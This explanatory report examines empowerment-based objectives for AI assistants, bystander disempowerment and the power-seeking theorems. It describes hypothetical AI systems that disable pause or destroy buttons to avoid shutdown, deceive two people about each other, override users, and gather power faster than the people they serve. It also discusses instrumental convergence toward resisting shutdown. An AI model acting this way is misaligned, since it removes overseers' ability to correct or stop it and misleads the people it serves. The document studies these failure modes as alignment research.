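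### Early versions in robots and games

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes three quantities for a robot to maximise, each replacing one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. The person's empowerment replaces the law against harming people, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the law that it must protect itself. The third quantity, which replaces the law of obedience, is the information that the person's actions carry about what the robot later senses. The robot can increase it by staying within the person's reach and responding to her reliably.

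In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises her empowerment would shield her without any instruction about lasers. It would also avoid standing so close that it got in her way.

Salge and Polani presented these as proofs of principle and pointed out two difficulties. First, the robot looks only a few steps ahead, so it might stop someone falling into a pit but couldn't recognise the benefit of a law that restricts people now to prevent damage later. Second, the three quantities conflict. If the person's empowerment always came first, the other two would never affect the robot's choices, because it could nearly always find a way to increase hers slightly. When the quantities were combined in a weighted sum, a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game saved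 itself first and let the player take a minor injury. Salge and Polani thought this might suit the player, who would still have a companion afterwards.

Du and colleagues then tested the idea with real users. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their commands but couldn't see the flags. Its reward was

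ordinary reward + c × (estimate of the person's empowerment)

where c sets how much empowerment counts. On average, players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent of the time with one trained without the extra term.

Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the computer tried ten random sequences of actions from each position and measured the variance of the lander's final positions. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If someone can reach only two places, 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she can reach eleven places evenly spaced along the same 10 metres, the variance drops to 10, but her empowerment rises to about 3.5 bits. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control.

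The estimate also depends on the lander's position and motion, regardless of who is steering. Players said the copilot made the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The study is good evidence that the extra term helps people land, but weaker evidence that it gives them more control.

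When Du and colleagues set c, the weight on empowerment, too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. The player wants to land, but landing ends the game and leaves her no further options. Suppose landing earns 100 points, while hovering keeps 2 bits of empowerment at each of 500 steps. Hovering then earns 1,000 × c points, which is more than landing earns whenever c is above 0.1.

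Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques (2021) had their assistant maximise the number of choices open to another agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that this number is simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. If the result of every action is certain, the two measures give the same ranking, since eight reachable states always amount to 3 bits of empowerment. If results are random, the count overstates control, as in the hall where every door leads to a random room.

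Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) describes one of their tests, in which a large reward, unknown to the assistant, lay at the end of a tunnel. The assistant moved aside to let the other agent in when it planned far enough ahead, but when it didn't, it blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have few places to go inside the tunnel.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues had the assistant maximise effective empowerment instead. Like Song and colleagues, they estimated it with contrastive learning, a neural-network method that can handle much more complicated environments than a small grid.

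However, effective empowerment is highest where people's behaviour varies. Suppose an assistant can drive Ruth to one of two streets. The first has a choir and a bridge club, and she picks the choir nine times in ten. The second has two cafés that she likes equally, and she picks between them at random. Her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits on the first street and 1 bit on the second, so an assistant that maximised it would take her to the cafés even if she would much prefer to go to the choir.

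### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such an assistant often writes a long block of code with one wrong assumption, and the programmer accepts the code and then has to fix it. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what is easy to predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

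Empower needs only a collection of programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the code that follows. The model is given the code before the cut but not the problem the program is meant to solve. Empower keeps the longest opening part of the continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that part and then stop.

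Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

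| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions shown per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Its widely quoted 31 per cent higher acceptance rate is a relative increase, and people still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. Because Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, each person accepted about 17 of them, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. So people preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but with 18 people this could easily be chance.

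The study can't show whether people liked Empower because it stopped in the right places or because it interrupted less and wrote shorter suggestions. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues also chose a threshold far looser than 0.8, equivalent to a probability of about one in sixteen. With that threshold, the assistant in the example above would learn to write the fourth token too, even though there was an even chance that the programmer wanted something else.

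They also ran a larger test, using the stricter threshold of 0.8, in which a second language model played the programmer. It attempted 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. This time they compared Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With Google's Gemma model as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower led to correct programs for 17.6 per cent of problems, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative.

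The paper's main result is an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant trained in the ordinary way, but the gain depended heavily on which models acted as programmer and assistant. With a larger Llama model as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, Empower scored 21.8 per cent, while the same assistant without training, limited to ten tokens, scored 19.8 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference could be chance. Still, Empower scored highest in every pairing, which suggests that where an assistant stops matters as well as how much it writes.

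Both tests measured how useful the assistant was for a fixed task, not how much control the programmer had over the finished program.

### Whether predictable text means little control

Empower rests on a simple inequality. The information that the next token carries about the later text is

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token).

If the programmer's next token is almost certain, H is close to zero, and typing the token can convey almost no information. Ellis and colleagues claim only that H is an upper limit on this information. They estimate H roughly, using a single continuation and a language model's prediction of what people write.

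A token can be hard to predict and still not matter. If ten names for a variable are equally likely, choosing one carries 3.3 bits of information about the program's text but doesn't change what the program does. An assistant trained this way might still stop to let the programmer choose the name, which is another example of the problem of trivial control.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. The inequality limits effective empowerment but not empowerment itself, so a choice can be perfectly predictable and still matter a great deal, as Ruth's choice of choir would if she went every Thursday. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to assistants that automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. Such an assistant would book choir for Ruth every week. She might be grateful, but under the same rule the assistant would eventually make every decision she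 makes predictably, which is how she came to have no decisions left.

In a code editor, the programmer decides whether to accept each suggestion. An assistant that acts before she approves removes that safeguard. Even in the editor, people with unusual aims are at a disadvantage. If most programs round prices to the nearest penny, the assistant will tend to suggest that, and someone who needs to round down has to notice that the suggestion is wrong for her program.

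*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure people's power, based on a model of how they would behave given each goal they might have. The model can include what people know about the AI system's actions and what they expect others to do. Unlike empowerment, a measure like this could give a low score to the man who wrongly thinks his door is locked. The assistant still doesn't have to work out which goal a person has, but it needs a good model of how people pursue goals, and someone has to decide which goals to include.

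### Whether an assistant should maximise a person's options

Cannell makes a much bolder claim in his essay, which is about AI far more capable than any coding assistant. He argues that knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so if people care enough about the distant future, the best plans for most goals begin by gaining more of these things. In his view, a safe AI system would therefore not need a detailed model of human values. It could empower us instead, and this would still help us if our values later changed.

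An obvious objection is that people want options partly in order to use them. In the discussion under the essay, Charlie Steiner argues that an AI system whose only goal was to make him powerful would oppose his using that power on anything. Suppose Ruth has £100 that grows by 5 per cent a year. She could spend it on dinner tonight, but if she waited ten years she would have £163 and could do more with it. The same will be true in ten years' time, so a system that maximises what she *could* do never has a reason to let her spend the money.

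Having a child is a harder case because it commits years of the parents' time and money. Cannell accepts that an AI system built to empower only certain people might try to end reproduction, though he thinks a system with a broader target would be less likely to try.

Whether a promise counts as a loss of options depends on the measure. If Ruth promises to look after her great-niece every Thursday, she could still go to choir instead, so her empowerment hasn't changed. But if she always keeps her word, her effective empowerment on Thursdays drops to zero. A system that maximised effective empowerment would discourage the promise, while one that maximised empowerment would accept it only because she could break it. Neither takes into account that other people can rely on a promise, which is what makes it valuable.

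Another commenter mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and cites the hovering copilot as evidence that the problem is real. Cannell replies that hovering is best only over a short horizon. If the lander had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the ground, a system that looked further ahead would land. This is a good answer for the lander, but the commenter points out that a longer horizon makes the saving problem worse, because the system then won't let you spend.

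Cannell also argues that much apparent spending is exchange. The submarine trip, for example, turns money into knowledge and a good story, which brings social influence. But plenty of people would enjoy the trip even if they could never tell anyone. He concedes that an expensive meal at home alone is spending, and that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value. He would use learned human values for the rest, which is why the title includes "almost". This is a large concession, because the system then has to judge when a person's short-term wishes should take priority, which it can't do using empowerment alone.

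Steiner's deeper worry is that the system might change what people want. Someone who wanted only power would never spend it, so the system would have a reason to make everyone want only power, whatever they cared about before. Cannell answers that a very capable system could more easily gain wealth for people than retrain them to gain it, and that empowering *them* would mean nothing unless the system preserved their identity. Steiner replies that the system would treat identity as a constraint and change everything else it could. Cannell partly agrees, and expects that without protection for people's identity, the system would push them to keep sacrificing the present for the long term.

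His best reply is that a system which empowered people would also give them power over itself, so they could tell it to stop. Whether it would do so depends on when it calculates their empowerment. Suppose Ruth can order it to give away her cottage. Before she gives the order, she has more empowerment if the system will obey, because there is one more thing she can bring about. Once she has given it, refusing would leave her with more options than obeying. A system that recalculated at that moment would refuse, and if she could predict this, she never really had the option. To give her that power, the system has to commit to obeying even when obedience will reduce her options. Salge and Polani's robot has some reason to do this, because it gains by responding reliably.

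The commenter JenniferRM makes the point with the most extreme case, a person who has lived for centuries and decides to end her life. Cannell thinks a well-aligned system would prevent suicide anyway, since most people who want to die would rather be rid of their suffering. Another commenter objects that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM's argument doesn't depend on who is right about suicide, because a maximiser would also resist anyone who wanted slightly less power than they could have. People often want that, for instance when they share control with a spouse or put savings out of their own reach.

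A system that followed the formula literally could also give people control they can't use. One commenter imagines a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different future, so by the formula her empowerment is enormous, but she has no idea which action leads where. Cannell recognises a similar problem in his own essay. Some string of characters you could type right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and by the simple formula that money is already yours. He says a practical measure should count only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

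A more modest proposal in the same discussion is that the system should offer help and wait for permission, like the old Microsoft Office paperclip. Ruth could then turn down an extra option, or give one up, without justifying it. The system would no longer be maximising her empowerment, but it could still use the measure to decide what to offer.

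## Bystanders, inequality and the options of many people

An AI assistant that keeps one person's options open can reduce other people's. Suppose Ruth's doctor has four appointments left this week and Ruth can't decide when to go, so her AI system provisionally books three of them. Her neighbour, whom the system has no information about, also needs to see the doctor this week. He could have picked any of the four, which is 2 bits of choice, but now he has to take the one that is left, which is 0 bits.

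*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls this "bystander disempowerment". A bystander shares the user's surroundings and can act in them, but the assistant isn't trying to help him. The paper measures his loss as a difference:

bystander disempowerment = his control with a reference assistant − his control with the trained assistant

Control here means effective empowerment a few steps ahead, summed over an episode, with later moments counting slightly less. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the baseline.

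The paper proves a theorem about when the difference is positive. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it gives the user more control now and later but gives the bystander less. Suppose the trained assistant makes three more of these trade-offs in an evening than the reference would, and each reduces the bystander's control by at least half a bit. He loses at least 1.5 bits. If everything else that the trained assistant does differently gains him at most 1 bit, he ends up at least half a bit worse off. The result is little more than simple arithmetic, because the theorem assumes a limit on his gains. But it does show that the surroundings alone don't determine how much control the bystander loses, since two assistants can have the same chances to help the user by reducing his control, and one may take them far more often.

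### How often it happens in a small grid

The paper's test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. They tried four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

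| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be chance in the first two rows but is too large for that in the last two, so the objective mattered most when the assistant could do most. Greater ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent once they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

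The power to freeze the bystander had the most striking effect. The researchers suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes him to remove it. When the other assistants calculated the user's empowerment, they already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to stop him.

Most of the other rates are harder to interpret. Under the paper's definition, a loss of any size counts as disempowerment, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would disempower him in about half of the layouts. A rate of 96 per cent is therefore clearly a systematic effect, but 43 or 56 per cent might be due to chance. The layouts also don't represent ordinary life, because the program that generates them starts the user next to boxes that can trap her.

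The choice of baseline also matters. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the trained assistant never moves the box, whereas an assistant that acts at random sometimes frees him by accident. The bystander is therefore worse off with the trained assistant than with the random one, but no worse off than with no assistant. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on whether he had any claim to help.

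The published algorithm for estimating control tries each of a person's possible first moves, then has everyone, including the assistant, act at random until the third step. It would therefore tend to miss an assistant that reliably undid whatever the bystander did, like the servants who carry the man back to Locke's room. The simulated bystander also doesn't adapt to being blocked, whereas a real one would. Song and colleagues' method for estimating effective empowerment for agents that work with text might allow similar comparisons for assistants that book rooms or write code.

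One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her goals significantly less often, and the bystander reached his more often. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is difficult in a busy street.

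Ruth's neighbour might instead get an assistant of his own. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents differ from earlier technologies because they act as delegates and compete directly with other people's agents. The outcome then depends on whether someone has an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. If Ruth's system checks for cancelled appointments every second and her neighbour's checks every hour, he will rarely get one, even though they both have assistants. Sharp and colleagues think that agents could widen or narrow existing divides, depending partly on how companies release their models.

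### Scoring what one person can achieve

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for an AI system that takes account of everyone the system affects. They revised it a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The objective measures how well people could reach any goal they might have, regardless of what they actually want, which is close to what the capability approach assesses. Most of its formulas follow from axioms like those used to rank option sets.

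The calculation begins with one person and one possible goal, such as being at choir on Thursday. The robot estimates the chance that she would reach the goal if she had it, then multiplies that chance by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, once for each step it would take her. If she would get there in two steps nine times out of ten, her capability for that goal is 0.99² × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. The estimate allows for mistakes and false beliefs, so a man who wrongly thinks his door is locked has a capability of zero for leaving.

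The capabilities are then combined into a score for the person, which this report calls goal-attainment power:

power = log₂ (sum of capability^ζ over all her possible goals)

If she can reach any one of four goals for certain, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as she would on the empowerment measure. The exponent ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, is greater than 1 to give more weight to reliability. For a lift that goes the wrong way one time in ten, the score is log₂ (0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits, if we ignore delay. If the lift goes up or down at random, the score is log₂ (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit, and a negative score means that the outcome depends more on chance than on her choices.

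Someone still has to list the possible goals, and if the list includes every colour scheme, trivial options raise this score just as they raise empowerment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score when some goals come in many more versions than others. They suggest treating every state of the world as a goal instead, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

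### Adding up over people and time

Adding together everyone's bits would treat two people with 1 bit each the same as one with none and one with 2. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least:

total = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people)

where ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, the formula gives these results for two people.

| First person | Second person | Sum inside the logarithm | Total |
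|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
| 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 + ¼ = 1.25 | −0.32 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 1 + 1/1,024 ≈ 1.001 | −0.001 |

However much power the second person gains, the total never gets back to 0, so the robot could never justify taking the first person's last bit by giving more to the second. But the formula lets the robot make up for taking one option from someone who has many by giving two to another person with as many, or five to someone with twice as many.

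The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is −log₂ 1.5 ≈ −0.58. If the robot takes the first person's bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum inside the logarithm falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the total rises to −0.32. In general, the formula protects someone's last bit against any gain to k other people who have 1 bit each only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. With ξ = 1 and a large population, that aversion may be too weak to secure those rights.

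Under the formula, every additional person also lowers the total. One person with 1 bit gives a total of 1, and two people with 1 bit each give 0. This is awkward if the number of people can change, because a robot that could influence the birth rate would have a reason to reduce it. Heitzig and Potham say only that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare economics.

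Totals at different times combine in much the same way. Without discounting, and with the parameter for inequality over time set to 1, two years with totals of 1 and 1 score 0, while totals of 0 and 2 score −0.32. The robot therefore prefers steady power to a bad year followed by a good one, although enough good years could outweigh the bad one. A discount makes the near future count more, and another parameter makes the robot prefer a guaranteed future to a gamble.

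The robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. With the setting used in the 2025 simulation, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham use random choice because any formula for power leaves something out, and a robot that maximised the formula fully might drive whatever is missing to a terrible level. But random choice also means the robot will occasionally do something that scores badly on the formula. They discuss a robot that has a small chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

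### Menus, buttons and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective, using small invented situations with one person in them. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer, each of which leads to a different goal. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible. But the person makes mistakes, and the more options there are, the more often she picks one she didn't want. If β measures how reliably she chooses, the best number is about

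(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both equal to 2, the formula gives 7.39 − 1 ≈ 6.4, so the best menu has about six options. The person gets what she wants 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, 60 per cent from six and 24 per cent from 24. Her power is 0.63, 1.09 and 0.50 bits respectively. This may be a reason to avoid choice overload, but someone who gets the wrong thing four times in ten may not feel well served by the best menu. The formula also doesn't specify which six options to offer. For a robot with only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest choosing the functions that together best cover the goals the person might have.

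Suppose Ruth's system can book her either choir or bridge but doesn't know which she wants. If it books choir without asking, she is certain to reach one goal and can't reach the other, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0. If it gives her two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and her power is log₂ (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1. If it labels the buttons and commits to doing what the labels say, she can reach either goal, and her power is log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit. This is the highest of the three values, so the system makes the commitment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person who isn't sure what the system will do. If the system can bind itself, committing to its best plan is never worse than keeping its plans open, and is usually better.

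But Ruth isn't perfectly rational. If she presses the right button with probability p, the labelled buttons give her log₂(2p²) bits, which is above zero only if p is greater than about 0.71. Below that, the robot scores higher by booking choir without asking. It doesn't know which club she wants, so if both are equally likely, she gets her choice half the time. With the buttons, she might have got it 70 per cent of the time. This happens because the reward for reliability makes one certain goal worth more than two fairly likely ones. A ζ closer to 1 would mostly solve this problem but also weaken the robot's reason to make people's options dependable.

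Asking for confirmation also helps with mistakes. Suppose Ruth gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching her goal by 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. If it asks once whether she is sure, and starts again when her answers differ, her capability rises to 0.96 and the chance that it ends up doing the wrong thing falls from 10 per cent to about 1. A second confirmation would take slightly more time than it was worth. (The 2025 version recommended two confirmations for the same figures, because it left out the delay in the final, successful round.)

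This calculation assumes that the robot cares only about her present power and has committed to obeying once she confirms. The commitment matters because an irreversible order uses up a choice, which gives a robot that cares about her future power a reason to keep asking her to confirm. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would eventually obey, because otherwise she would never have had the option. But as with Ruth's order to give away her cottage, that argument works only for a robot that has committed in advance.

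### The pause button

The robot can also decide whether to let a person pause or destroy it. Suppose she can reach 100 goals with its help and 90 while it is paused. A working pause button gives her one more goal, but she loses ten while the robot is paused. If she would have it paused a fraction p of the time, she loses about 10p goals on average, so the button is worth having only if p is below roughly 1 in 10. The full calculation gives about 1 in 11.

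Destruction is permanent, so the robot would disable a destroy button unless it thought the person was extremely unlikely to press it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of numbers, the robot prevents its own destruction. It lets people pause it unless they depend on it too much or are too likely to pause or destroy it.

The more useful the robot is, the lower the value of p at which it disables the pause button. If it raised the number of her reachable goals from 50 to 100, the same formula would lead it to disable the button whenever p was above about 1 per cent. The 2026 appendix also contains an error, because it gives these amounts in bits but calculates with them as if they were numbers of goals. If the robot's help really were worth 10 bits, the threshold would be about 0.1 per cent instead of 9 per cent. A pause button matters most for a very capable system that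 runs a large part of people's lives, and this objective gives such a system the strongest reason to disable it. The model also assumes that the robot's help is always real, although people may press the button because they have noticed that something is wrong with the robot.

### Evidence and conjecture

The results on menus, confirmations, commitments and pausing come with proofs, although some thresholds are approximations or were calculated numerically. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests, but only as hypotheses, that the robot would follow social norms, usually divide resources equally and be slow to give people the means to harm themselves or others. The 2025 version contains small worked examples of several of these behaviours.

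In one example, the robot can give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds to what she can do, just as the door to the empty lift shaft adds to Ruth's empowerment. But if she has 100 goals within reach and the robot looks far ahead, it will provide the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step is below about one in a million. That much caution seems right for a coma pill, but it would be too restrictive for ladders or strong drink.

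In the example about resources, the robot divides money equally between two people if power in bits grows in proportion to money or more slowly. If power grows with the square of the money, the robot gives everything to one person. AI agents could be such a resource if a large team can do things that small teams can't. An objective designed to reduce inequality might then favour concentrating the agents among a few people, unless ξ were set higher.

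Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a simulated grid with one robot and one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot counted every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one she wanted. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour over several steps without the robot guessing what the person wants. But the test involved only one person, so it can't show whether the formula treats people fairly. The grid also had no pause button. The 2026 paper announced a companion paper with larger tests, but that paper does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

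### Lies, growing AI power and wrong models

Heitzig and Potham list several ways in which their robot might behave badly, including deceiving people about each other. In their example, two people can each insist or give way. If both give way, each has a ¾ chance of reaching their goal. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a ⅓ chance. Each person will do the opposite of what they expect the other to do, so the robot convinces each of them that the other will insist, and both give way. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total is about −1.8, compared with −3.3 when one insists and both know it.

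Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since their metric counts it as an increase in people's power. They also suggest a penalty for gaps between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do. The penalty seems necessary because the formula otherwise counts a false belief against the robot only if the belief stops someone from reaching a goal, so a lie that works out well would not count against it. People who discovered that the robot had lied to them would also have less reason to believe the labels on its buttons.

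The robot could also gain power faster than people do. In one hypothetical case, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, most of which have labels that only a machine can read. It gives the person the few she can use and keeps the rest, because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help her. Her power grows with every box, but the robot's grows faster. In a variation, the robot has to flip its own switches before it can open the next box, and it does. A robot doing scientific research might be in the same position if people could understand only some of its findings. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem while human power is also rising.

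Republicans would say that it is, because the person's power increasingly depends on the robot's continued good behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest an adjustment that partly meets this objection. The robot would assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down for good, or of becoming corrupted and working to *reduce* human power. It would then have a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. Under this rule, Ruth's system might leave some of her letters for her to answer, so she could still manage without it. How many it left would depend on the chance of failure its designers chose.

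Heitzig and Potham's last worry is that all the scores depend on the robot's model of how people behave, and training could produce a model that is convenient but wrong. They call the result "wishful thinking" and want independent teams to look for such failures. The model could also be too pessimistic. If Ruth would press the right button 80 per cent of the time but the model predicts 70, the robot will book choir without asking. Because she no longer gets to choose, the robot will get no evidence to correct its mistake.

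## Whether AI agents that seek power would take options from people

Heitzig and Potham's robot may protect people's options badly, but those options are at least part of its objective. Most AI agents have other goals, such as trading shares or writing software. Many researchers worry that capable agents with such goals would gather options for themselves and leave people with fewer.

1. Most goals are easier to reach with more options.
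2. Capable AI agents will therefore tend to keep the options they have and gain new ones.
3. Resources and influence are limited, so what these agents gain, others lose.
4. People will therefore have fewer options.

Philosophers call the idea behind the first two steps "instrumental convergence". Whatever an agent ultimately wants, money and knowledge will probably help, and it can't do much once someone has switched it off.

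In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence combines the two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might also want some power, but far less than it would need to disempower humanity.

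### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known formal support for the argument. Suppose an agent can go left, to one final state, or right, where it can choose among three. It will stay in the final state permanently and cares only about that state's value. If we draw the values of the four states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best in three cases out of four.

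The proof uses symmetry and doesn't assume any particular spread of values. For example, the values 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four states, one on the left and three on the right, in 24 ways. Going left is better only when the 10 is on the left, which happens in 6 arrangements. Swapping the 10 with any of the three values on the right makes going right better, so each of these 6 arrangements has three counterparts that favour right, or 18 in total. Turner and colleagues show that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of final states as favour the smaller one.

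Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as the average, over its possible goals, of how well its best plan would do from then on. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 after going left and 0.75 after going right. Its empowerment would be 0 bits after going left and 1.58 bits after going right. They prefer their own measure partly because empowerment requires a fixed number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment never settles on a value as the number of steps grows, because it depends on whether that number is odd or even.

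Being switched off counts as a single final state. If there are 999 others, shutdown is the best one for only one goal in a thousand. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen. Most ways of assigning rewards, even those unrelated to the game's real score, therefore make it better to stay alive.

The result depends on the agent looking far ahead. An agent that cared only about the next moment would be as likely to go left as right. Gaining options can also require a detour. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to only two of them. The long road gives the agent more power (0.75 versus 0.67), but the short road is better for two of the three destinations. Turner and colleagues prove that this can happen, so their theorem isn't just a consequence of how they define power.

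Turner and colleagues' theorem is about perfect policies for many possible rewards, whereas real AI systems learn imperfect policies from rewards that somebody chose. A company that trains a system to stop when asked doesn't choose the system's goals at random, so "three in four" is not the probability that a trained system will go right. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the later steps of the argument.

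### Whether most goals predict behaviour

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If it most values being switched off, it will switch itself off, however many rearrangements of its values would favor staying on. A defender can reply that we count rearrangements only because we don't know the agent's values. But that reply works only if the count is evidence about which values the agent is likely to have.

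Thorstad shows how arbitrary the count can be by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose going left now lets our agent choose one of ten breeds of sheep to count for ever. With ten final states on the left and three on the right, going left is best in 10 of 13 cases, or 77 per cent.

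This result implies that we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would value all the sheep about equally, counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do. Measures of human options had the same problem with fonts and colour schemes. Money is still useful for many goals because it can buy things that differ in ways that matter to an agent, but the theorem can't establish which differences matter.

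Whether seeking power is worthwhile also depends on how hard it is to gain. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might not work. Suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with three states on the right and one on the left, but that going right reduces the value the agent gets by 0.25. Going right is then best in about 50 per cent of cases instead of 75. If the reduction is 0.5, going right is best in only 27 per cent.

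Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is compatible with the three-in-four result. Our agent has four complete plans: go left, or go right and pick one of three states. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but three of the four begin by going right.

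For decisions made in sequence, Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards preserving the agent's own desires and towards leaving less to chance. The bias against chance arises because a guaranteed outcome may be exactly what the agent wants, while a gamble mixes good outcomes with bad. In one of his examples, the agent has a 38 per cent probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29 per cent probability of choosing the one that leaves most. This bias could favour shutdown, because keeping a very disruptive agent running may make the future less predictable.

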